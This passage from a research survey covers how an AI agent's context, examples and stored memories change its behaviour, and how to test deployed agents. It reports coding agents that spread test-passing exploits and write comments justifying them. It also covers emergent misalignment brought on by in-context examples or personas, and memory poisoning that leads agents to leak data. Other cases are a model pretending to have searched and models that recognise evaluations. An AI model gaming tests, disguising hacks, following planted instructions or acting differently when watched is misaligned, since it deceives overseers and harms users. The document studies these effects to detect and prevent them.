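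This is the most direct comparison between finding an exploit through repeated attempts and getting it from another agent. On these problems, repeated attempts with feedback almost never led to one of the known exploits unless another agent had supplied it. The targets may have found other shortcuts, since the researchers counted only three kinds of exploit.

Hu and colleagues also combined the example programs with feedback, letting a model that failed on its first attempt revise its program for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 used an exploit in 24.9% of these cases, compared with 0.4% in a single attempt. Eight independent attempts at 0.4% would include an exploit only about 3% of the time, so the feedback probably mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.8% to 19.2%, but repeated attempts alone could explain this rise, since eight independent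 attempts at 3.8% would give 27%. These comparisons are rough, because problems that models fail on the first attempt are harder than average and the rounds ended as soon as a program passed.

Exploits also spread through a shared record of every agent's submissions and results. With the Qwen source on the team, 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were hacks, compared with none of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 pooled their work through shared messages, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incident doesn't show the effect of context alone, because agents had already used such message boards during training.

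### After the original source has left

An exploit can outlast the agent that introduced it. Hu and colleagues built chains of six agents based on the same target model. The first agent saw programs from the source, and each later agent saw only programs its predecessor had written for other problems. The researchers forwarded programs that passed the ordinary tests, whether or not they were hacks.

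On the full set of problems, the exploit generally became rarer along the chain because the agents also wrote many genuine solutions, which diluted the hacks. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on problems that the target model, without examples, solved in at most half of its attempts. When Qwen was the source, hacking on these problems remained common in the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, even though only the first agent in each chain had seen Qwen's programs.

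When Gemma was the source, hacking became more common along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Gemma's programs had usually contained only the exploit, while later agents placed it inside otherwise normal code and added comments that justified it. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers used as a judge, found that these justifications became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

Models were also much more likely to imitate the sixth agent's programs than the original source's. With ten examples, the hacking rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 14.7% to 83.2% for a fresh copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate stayed low, at 1.4%.

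The justifications are the closest thing to a new strategy in this experiment, since the agents added them without being asked. They may have spread without any agent trying to persuade the next one. If agents copy a program more readily when its comments make the exploit look legitimate, such programs will become more common along the chain. Removing the comments from the same programs would test whether the comments or the better-disguised code led agents to copy them.

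### When hacking grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for whether a rare exploit spreads. Suppose that a small fraction x of the programs passed on are hacks and that each new agent sees k of them. Let θ₁ be the probability that the agent writes a hack after seeing exactly one, and let u₀ be the probability that it writes a passing program when it sees none. The fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is then about Rx, where

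R = kθ₁/u₀.

The fraction grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

In a made-up case, each attempt is given five shared programs as examples, 1% of the shared programs are hacks, θ₁ = 0.10 and u₀ = 0.25. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 will have a hack among their examples. Those 50 lead to about 5 new hacks, while all 1,000 attempts together produce about 250 other passing programs. The share of hacks rises from 1% to about 2%, so R is about 2. On easier problems with u₀ = 0.80, there would be about 5 new hacks and 800 other passing programs, and the share of hacks would fall to about 0.6%. The hack spreads only on the harder problems, where genuine solutions are scarcer, even though the agent is equally likely to copy it in both cases.

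For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard problems, the researchers estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included a justification. With five examples, an R of 3.40 means θ₁ was about 68% of u₀. R was below 1 on the hard problems without a justification, and on the full set of problems with or without a justification.

The researchers then tested dilution by adding genuine solutions to the programs each agent could pass on. They predicted that hacking would stop growing once genuine solutions made up about 53% of those programs. Hacking grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. Each condition had only three chains, but the results fit the prediction well.

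The formula assumes that agents respond in the same way all along the chain, but the justifications changed how they responded. It also applies only while hacks are rare, so an exploit with R below 1 could still spread if it started out common.

### Code review

Review can lower R by keeping hacks out of the material that agents pass on. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of hacks and a fraction a_N of other passing programs, R becomes R × a_H/a_N. When R is 3.40, the reviewer has to accept hacks less than 29% as often as other programs to bring R below 1. Accepting 20% of hacks and 90% of other programs would reduce R to 0.76, and the exploit would die out. If the reviewer accepted 40% of hacks and still accepted 90% of other programs, R would be 1.51 and hacking would still spread, but more slowly.

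Hu and colleagues tested review with the Qwen source as planner, but not in the chains. When they asked the coding agent to check whether its own program really solved the problem, hacking fell for every model, but most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks, but most of these agents let more through when the prompt said that the program had passed all its tests, a result that the exploits falsify. Reviewers that accepted almost no hacks also rejected some genuine solutions. This wastes work and also removes solutions that would dilute an exploit in the shared material.

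## Examples and stored memories that change conduct on unrelated tasks

The coding agents that copied an exploit were working on the same kind of problem as the agent that supplied it, but material in the context can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Researchers first saw this spillover after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and that it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that didn't involve code. When a model learns one narrow kind of bad conduct and then behaves badly much more widely, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

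Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. The prompt contains a series of requests with bad answers, all on one narrow subject, followed by an unrelated question.

### Bad advice as examples and as documents

Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and they found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that "context" is too vague, because it covers both examples, which show the model how to answer, and documents, which only give it something to consult. The earlier prompts exposed the model to harmful text and also invited it to continue in the same way.

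To separate the two, the researchers presented sets of eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports as an assistant's replies to questions, with an open slot for the next reply. They also presented the same answers, word for word, as excerpts from documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 other questions. A second model scored each answer, and a coherent answer with a very low score counted as misaligned.

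With the finance examples, 30.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same text appeared as documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rates were almost the same on the 35 of the 64 questions that had nothing to do with money or physical risk. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model given examples recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model given documents suggested learning a few phrases of the language. Human raters who didn't know which version the model had seen found the same gap.

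The researchers also presented one set of finance answers in several other ways.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples with an open slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

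The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. The high rates in the last two rows are not very surprising, since the prompt included an instruction to imitate bad advice. The rate was zero when harmless documents came with the same instruction. The first row is more interesting because the model continued the pattern without being instructed to.

A related test replaced the examples in the prompt with a description of a persona (a character with its own attitudes and way of speaking) that gives such advice. The model gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, more often than with the examples, so it didn't need the examples to learn how to behave badly.

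Afonin and colleagues' explanation fits these results if "following the context" means continuing a pattern of behaviour. It also fits another test, in which the user's message told Gemini to continue the bad pattern. Between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned, but when a system message, which has higher priority, described the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition were misaligned.

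The effect varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time with finance examples, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. But Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from those three, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Adding examples did not always increase the effect. Gemini's rate in the finance test fell from about 41% with two examples to 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. This comparison used only one set of examples, so the particular examples may have mattered as well as their number.

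### A persona inferred from harmless facts

Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers with biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as where he was born and what music he liked. None of the facts expressed a political or moral view, and none identified him on its own. After about six facts, the model answered questions about its own name, parents and birthplace with Hitler's details half the time. After 15, it almost always did.

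Its answers to other questions changed too. On five questions about topics like gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world, its average score for good conduct fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. These questions seem especially likely to bring out a dictator's opinions. On a broader set of 38 questions, including some about daily life and science, the score fell only from about 91 to 74.

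The mixture formula for selection can produce such a sudden change. If the persona's odds start at 1 to 729 and each fact triples them, its probability is about 4% after three facts, 50% after six and 96% after nine. A tester who stopped at three facts would see almost no effect.

Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on a formatting tag. In the prompt, they mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model almost always took on the persona when a new question carried the tag, and stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it didn't. The effect reversed when they tagged the assistant's answers instead, which shows that the model had picked up the connection from the prompt. Fine-tuned models can have similar triggers. According to *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment that a corrective measure seems to have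 removed can return when a question contains cues from the original training.

The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with up to 90 examples, although fine-tuning on these lists had changed models' behaviour in earlier work. It did work with facts about US presidents and the Terminator. The researchers suggest that the context can bring out a persona only if the training data describes it well, as it does for famous people and film characters.

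A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that Llama's responses sometimes included a remark that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues agreed that the effect is largely role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models represent the claims they make in role-play as true. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates this from a model's internal activations. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin may produce the claim that light travels through an invisible ether, while the probe still classifies the claim as false.

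Across 15 historical personas, prompts and biographical facts changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings. False claims that the persona would have believed still scored somewhat higher on the probe than false claims on the same topics that it would have rejected. Neutral facts, or facts shuffled from several people's lives, did not produce this difference.

Fine-tuning could have a larger effect on what the model internally represented as true, depending on the training data. On a probe's scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a historical persona raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the persona models defended their false claims 14% of the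 time, compared with 56% for the misaligned models. The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of model were tested on different statements, and the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues also didn't test models that had become misaligned through examples in a prompt, so it is unclear whether those examples would change the probe's scores as little.

### Personal memories that change professional decisions

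An agent's stored memories can influence it in a similar way, even if nobody is trying to change its behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how personal preferences affect professional tasks to which they don't apply. In one scenario, the agent's memory records that the user likes to skim novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check beforehand instead of a "comprehensive" one.

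The researchers built 105 scenarios of this kind, covering five preferences (such as saving money or accepting risk) and seven professional fields. They ran each scenario five times under each of three conditions:

- **No memory:** the agent received only the task and some standard instructions.
- **Neutral memory:** it also received mundane episodes from the user's personal life.
- **Biased memory:** it received episodes of similar length and detail that revealed one of the preferences.

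They then calculated the percentage of important settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. If a task has four such settings and the biased memory worsens three, the rate is 75%. The rate with the neutral memory shows how often settings get worse just because the prompt contains extra personal text, so the difference between the two rates measures the effect of the preference.

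Biased memories worsened 38% to 83% of the settings, depending on the model, while neutral memories worsened 5% to 12%. This gap is strong evidence that the preference in the biased memories caused most of the change. All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models.

Some of the effect came from shared words, since a memory about a "quick" read can make the setting "quick" more likely. To test this, the researchers gave each scenario the memories from another scenario with the same preference but no words in common with the task. The difference between biased and neutral memory fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Shared words explain more than half of the effect for GPT-5.4 but only a small part for Gemini.

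In these tests, the prompt contained each memory in full, including the personal circumstances. Dabas and colleagues also tested three widely used memory systems, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, which select what to store from a conversation and what to retrieve later. All the models still drifted. The systems often removed the circumstances in which the user had expressed a preference, so a remark about holidays could become a general rule to choose the cheapest option. The agent had no way to tell that the rule didn't apply to its task. A human assistant with the same note might well make the same choice, so the memory system is partly at fault.

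Telling models to ignore irrelevant memories helped only somewhat. For GPT-5.4, the share of worsened settings fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

These rates are weak evidence of how often drift happens in ordinary use. The researchers built each scenario by having a language model revise it over four attempts, aiming for as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Most of the other models drifted even more, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-5.2, but the scenarios are still worst cases. Many real tools do have vulnerable settings. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools, and the same procedure then produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a repository of regulated health software public instead of private.

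### Why selection fits better than composition

The models in these experiments could already produce the behaviours that the context brought out. A short description of a persona was enough to produce misaligned answers, and each unsafe setting was a value that the tool offered. In Llama 3.3 70B, biased memories shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or frugal. When Dabas and colleagues shifted the activations the opposite way, the model went back to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The memory therefore seems to work much like an instruction that the model can already follow.

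Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, bad advice or insecure code is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and the model continues as that character would. This would explain why the effect spreads to other subjects, and why lists of cities and dishes, which don't suggest a particular character, had no effect in the prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

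They say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person, fictional character or other persona in the training data would count against the idea that the model is selecting a familiar persona. This test is hard to apply because the training data contains so many characters that almost any behaviour resembles that of one of them. A sharper test would use an invented person with an unusual combination of traits. If facts about this person led a model to act in ways that followed from the combination but from none of the traits alone, persona selection would be a poor explanation.

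A model's internal states might also provide evidence. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on a known list of tasks and found a typical internal direction for each. On familiar tasks, the network's state was close to a weighted mixture of these directions, whose weights followed the mixture formula's probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, networks with sufficiently varied training relied on other directions, nearly at right angles to the first set. Removing those other directions eliminated at least 85% of what the networks gained from context on unfamiliar tasks, but at most 4% on the main familiar ones.

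Yan and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements from one of three personas. The weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95, as expected if the model selects an existing persona. But they had derived the three directions from the same personas, and the fit could only divide weight among them, so it was a weak test of whether the model had formed a new one. A state mostly outside the directions for all relevant known personas would be better evidence against selection, although researchers could never be sure that their list of personas was complete.

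The tagged prompts come closest to composition. The model had probably never seen that tag paired with Hitler, so it had to connect a familiar persona to a new condition. But the prompt demonstrated the connection many times, so the model didn't have to work it out from its own actions.

None of these experiments shows a new multi-step strategy. The misaligned models wrote single answers, and the agents with biased memories made single tool calls. A change of persona or preference could still affect a long task by leading an agent to use a different strategy it has already learned, much as the wording of the instructions changed how pricing agents competed. To test for a new strategy, researchers could give an agent a biased memory and a task with many steps, then compare its actions with those of an agent told directly to act on the same preference. If both agents take the same actions,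 the memory has only selected a strategy that a direct instruction would also have produced.

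## Testing a deployed agent whose behaviour depends on its history

Testing the agents in the tool-drift experiments only without their memories would have revealed none of the drift. To catch it, a tester has to treat the memory as part of the system under test, along with the model, its instructions, its tools and any other agents whose messages it reads, because a change in any of these can change the result. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the instructions it receives on the claude.ai website than without any instructions. The wording of a tool's reply can also matter. In one test in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the model looked safe only because a tool returned the message "Task complete", which made the model stop before the step at which it could have leaked data.

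If B is the behaviour a tester worries about, its rate in deployment is

P(B) = Σ_h P(h) P(B | h),

where P(h) is the share of sessions with history h. A test from a blank history measures one term of this sum, P(B | blank). However many times the tester repeats it, the other terms remain unknown.

### Rare histories and sample size

If a tester runs the agent 300 times from a blank history and sees no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate from a blank history is below about 1%. This is the same 3/n limit that applies to a run of unsuccessful attempts.

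Suppose the agent is then deployed for 100,000 sessions. In 2% of them, it reaches a history in which the behaviour occurs 30% of the time, and in the rest the behaviour never occurs. There are then 2,000 risky sessions and about 600 failures. The tester's conclusion was correct, since the blank-history rate in this example is zero, but it didn't apply to the sessions that failed.

Drawing the 300 runs from real sessions would help, but the tester could still miss the behaviour. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, so the probability that none of 300 independent runs shows the behaviour is 0.994^300, or about 16%. The tester would need 498 runs to reduce that probability to 5%. The chance of detection also depends on how the tester spreads the runs over sessions.

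| Test | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 300 runs from a blank history | 100% |
| 10 runs from each of 30 real sessions | 55% |
| 1 run from each of 300 real sessions | 16% |
| 9 runs from the risky history | 4% |

Running each of 30 sessions ten times is a poor use of 300 runs, because more than half the time none of the 30 sessions contains the risky history. But nine runs are enough once the tester knows which history is risky and can recreate it.

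### A test in six steps

A tester could proceed in this order:

1. Run the tasks from a blank history to get a baseline.
2. Collect the histories that deployment produces, or simulate them.
3. Run tasks in sequence, carrying the memory over from each to the next.
4. Return to chosen points in those runs, change one part of the history and continue from there.
5. Repeat the comparison with neutral or shuffled material in place of the real history.
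6. Test again when the model, memory, tools or companion agents change.

The baseline records how the agent behaves in its first session, for comparison in the later steps. It can't show whether that behaviour will last.

### Collecting realistic histories

The largest published attempt at the second step is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used a grading model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

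When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where they could be compared with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The replays compared less well with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, they beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average. Replaying conversations therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

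The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. Changes in conversations between releases mattered less, and alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

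Real histories also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from ordinary test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Replaying one reply misses much of an agent's behaviour, however, because the new model acts only once, from a history that an older model helped to write. The replay can't reach a risky history that the new model would have created through its own earlier actions. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

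A separate study of Codex used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge was a language model, so this doesn't prove that the simulation was accurate in every way that affects safety.

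Smaller deployers may do less testing than this. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation that runs 100 conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes. The simulation replaces every tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns plausible data, so, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't test persistent state or side effects.

Testing is even harder for outside evaluators, because OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to rank risks in chat roughly, but old chats contain little of the kind of history a present-day agent accumulates.

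### Running tasks in sequence

Running tasks one after another shows whether problems build up. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), an assistant works through its sessions in chronological order, and its memory and the state of its applications carry over. If it deletes the wrong file in one session, the file is still missing in the next. This is closer to real use than a test that repairs everything between tasks, but it makes the causes of failures harder to identify. A failure in session 40 could come from the assistant's memory, the missing file or a harder task.

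The tasks may also become riskier over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, from the 20 months before August 2001, when it was nearing collapse. The agent's violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated as it worked. An agent without memory also accumulated violations, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

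The researchers therefore separated the growth of the memory from the change in the tasks:

1. They built the agent's memory from the first 200 interactions of a stream, then from the first 400, and so on.
2. At each point, they gave the agent the same 40 requests without saving anything from them.
3. They ran every request again without memory.
4. They counted a violation as caused by memory if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and they could match the unsafe content to something in memory.

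In simulated medical and university offices, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a system that mainly keeps recent material. In a typical failure, the assistant stores notes about one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another.

The researchers stress-tested the agents with requests that had caused violations in a pilot, so these rates do not estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. The rates were lower for a random set of requests but showed the same rise. Because the researchers used identical requests at every point, there is convincing evidence that the growing memory caused the rise, rather than a change in the tasks.

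A test sequence must also include a later task that triggers the behaviour. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reports that some models with a malicious instruction in memory leaked no data when later asked to draft a message, but did when asked to send one. A tester who tried only drafting tasks would have judged these models safe. The score-then-learn protocol from the task streams has the same limit, because it can show how earlier tasks affect later ones only for the tasks in the stream.

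### Changing one memory at a time

To find out which part of a history matters, a tester can return to a saved point, change one thing and let the agent continue. The pricing experiments used this method with implanted plans. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses the same idea to score each memory an agent retrieves.

Just before an action, they make two copies of the agent's state. In one, a language model rewrites a single memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping its harmless facts. Both copies then continue to the end of the task, with the same tools and the same random seed (the number that starts the sampling). The researchers ask four questions about the pair:

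- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
- Did a breach of the rules disappear?
- Did a task that had failed now succeed?

They repeat this three times and take a majority vote on each question. The four answers make up the memory drift score.

In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks like a routine note and contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the routine-looking note stops the agent from sending the user's details to the attacker. A reader looking for odd wording would probably have picked the wrong memory.

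The method takes a lot of computation. With four memories per action and three repetitions, each action needs 3 × (1 + 4) = 15 continuations. A session of 20 actions would need 300 continuations, and because each continuation runs to the end of the task, they would contain about 3,150 actions in total.

The majority vote also often misses moderate effects. Suppose a memory causes a failure in 30% of continuations and the failure never happens without it. If the three repetitions are independent, at least two would show the difference only about 22% of the time. The vote can also falsely identify the memory as a cause. If the failure occurs 30% of the time with or without the memory, and the two copies vary independently, this would happen in about 11% of cases. Sharing a random seed should make it rarer. A tester who wants to know how much a memory matters would do better to run more pairs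 and report the failure rate on each side, including the cases where rewriting the memory made things worse.

Changing one memory at a time can also miss the cause of a failure. If either of two memories is enough to cause it, the agent still fails when only one is rewritten, so both look harmless. A tester can catch this by also changing memories in groups, but this takes even more runs.

Because the replays are too slow for live use, Pan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to predict the score before the agent acts. It clearly outperformed much larger models prompted to rank the memories. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4.1% of the memories were harmful. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless memories, the trained model caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would catch about 23 of the 41 harmful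 ones and wrongly flag about 96 harmless ones.

All three benchmarks contain memories that an attacker planted. The score may work less well for memories nobody meant to be harmful, such as a note that the user likes to skim novels, because they contain no harmful instruction to remove.

### Neutral and shuffled material

Removing a memory also shortens the context, and any extra text can affect a model. The tool-drift study used neutral memories to control for this. Reversing the rewards in the coding experiments similarly separated the effect of a score from the effect of the attempt it described.

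Shuffling an agent's history tests whether the order of its interactions matters separately from their content. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions before storing them, violations still generally rose as the memory grew, though much less for a memory organised as a tree, which places each new item according to what is already there. For most of the systems, the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. Shuffling is less informative for a multi-step strategy because it also destroys the links between an action and its result.

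Neutral material has to be unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory, and the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew longer. The researchers suggest that the length diluted the agents' attention to safety instructions and that the notes made access to passwords seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the notes were about configurations and services, so adding more of them could have had both effects. Repeating it with 20,000 tokens about gardening would test the effect of length alone.

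### Cues left over from training

Sometimes the history supplies a cue for behaviour that is already in the weights. In April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* showed that ordinary tests can miss such behaviour almost entirely. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good answers from an ordinary assistant. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. With instructions to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 25.0%. When only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the rate with those instructions was still 22.3%.

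The cue can be a topic as well as a format. One model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Further training on 10,000 good answers removed most of the effect of the insecure code. With the Python instruction, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, which is still about ten times the rate without it. That factor of ten is very uncertain, because 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models).

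An agent that has spent an hour writing Python has a context full of such cues, unlike an agent with a blank history. The study put its cues in the instructions and questions and didn't test long sessions, so the idea that an agent's own work could set off the behaviour is only a plausible guess. Testers can easily check this by asking the same general questions before and after a long coding session. Developers know what their fine-tuning data contained and can choose the cues accordingly, but outside testers usually have to guess.

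### When to test again

A fine-tuned model needs new tests, but smaller changes can matter too. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found that newer versions of OpenAI's models were not consistently safer than older ones when their memory contained a malicious instruction. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of cases on one agent platform and 30% on another, each with its longest memory. The difference is only four of the 20 test tasks, so its size is uncertain, but a test result from one platform may not hold on the other.

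Testers also need to watch the software that shortens old context. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to work across several context windows by compaction, which condenses the record when the window fills up. If an update makes the summaries leave out failed attempts, later actions will depend on a different history even though the user has noticed no change. Repeating all six steps after every update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to save the histories that have caused trouble before and rerun those first, since a few runs on each are enough to detect a large effect. These reruns can't reveal new risky histories, so the tester still needs a fresh sample of sessions.

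### What developers and evaluators test now

Developers already test some effects of history. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) covers long conversations, coding and computer-use tasks, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In long conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on the subject of biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance. Such tests examine history within a session. They may also examine memory from earlier sessions, depending on their design, but a label such as "multi-turn" or "agentic" doesn't show whether they do.

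OpenAI has started using replayed conversations in its pre-release reviews, according to a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The reviews now include real histories, although the chat version of the method still tests one reply at a time.

Better histories don't help much if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed about equally on most alignment tests, but it is unclear how much of that performance would carry over to real work.

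Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. METR's outside testing for that card concerned the automation of AI research. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more relevant to history-dependent behaviour because it covered the messages that agents had exchanged, but it took place after the attack.

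Most of the detailed public evidence on memory that carries over between sessions comes from academic work, which is fragmented. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found no family of benchmarks that requires an agent to manage its stored information, act on it and recover from bad memories within a single test. Newer benchmarks such as *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* combine more of these tasks, since the agent acts on what it has stored and its earlier mistakes affect its later work. Developers may run similar tests without publishing them.

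### The number of possible histories

One objection to testing histories is that there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of 100 tokens can take 10^500 forms, and agents' contexts are often thousands of times longer.

This rules out testing every history, but estimating the overall failure rate doesn't require it. A random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 100 million as in one of 10 million. Likewise, if 300 randomly chosen sessions show no failures, the overall failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%, however many histories are possible. Williams and colleagues similarly describe coverage as largely a matter of sample size and of recognising misbehaviour in the results.

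Random sampling is much worse at finding rare, severe failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, and having a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 30 million.

Testers can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and then correct for it. In the earlier example, suppose a filter flags 5% of sessions and these include 90% of the risky ones. The failure rate among flagged sessions is then 0.018 × 0.30 / 0.05 = 10.8%, so 30 runs from flagged sessions would miss the behaviour only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for 300 runs from all sessions. To correct for the heavier sampling, the tester multiplies 10.8% by 0.05, which gives 0.54%, most of the true overall rate of 0.6%. The tester still needs some runs from the other 95%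 of sessions to catch failures in risky sessions that the filter misses.

A sample of past sessions can't represent new kinds of history that appear after the tester collects it. A new tool or companion agent can produce such histories, and an attacker can deliberately create one that almost never arises by chance. Testers therefore need to construct histories to cover these cases and keep monitoring the agent after release. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects what an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in their two simulated offices, but its other published scores imply that at most about half of its alarms were correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without its memory.

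### Clearing the context

If an agent's accumulated history makes it hard to test, a developer could delete that history at regular intervals. Each deletion would return the agent to an empty history, which is the easiest condition to test.

A reset has to remove more than the conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents whose software clears the conversation, working notes and temporary tool results between chats but keeps the memory profile, so a claim the agent saved in the first chat can still affect the second. Files, application settings and messages from other agents can also survive a reset. Removing most of the saved memories may not be enough, since Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of biased memories could cause nearly as much drift as a full set.

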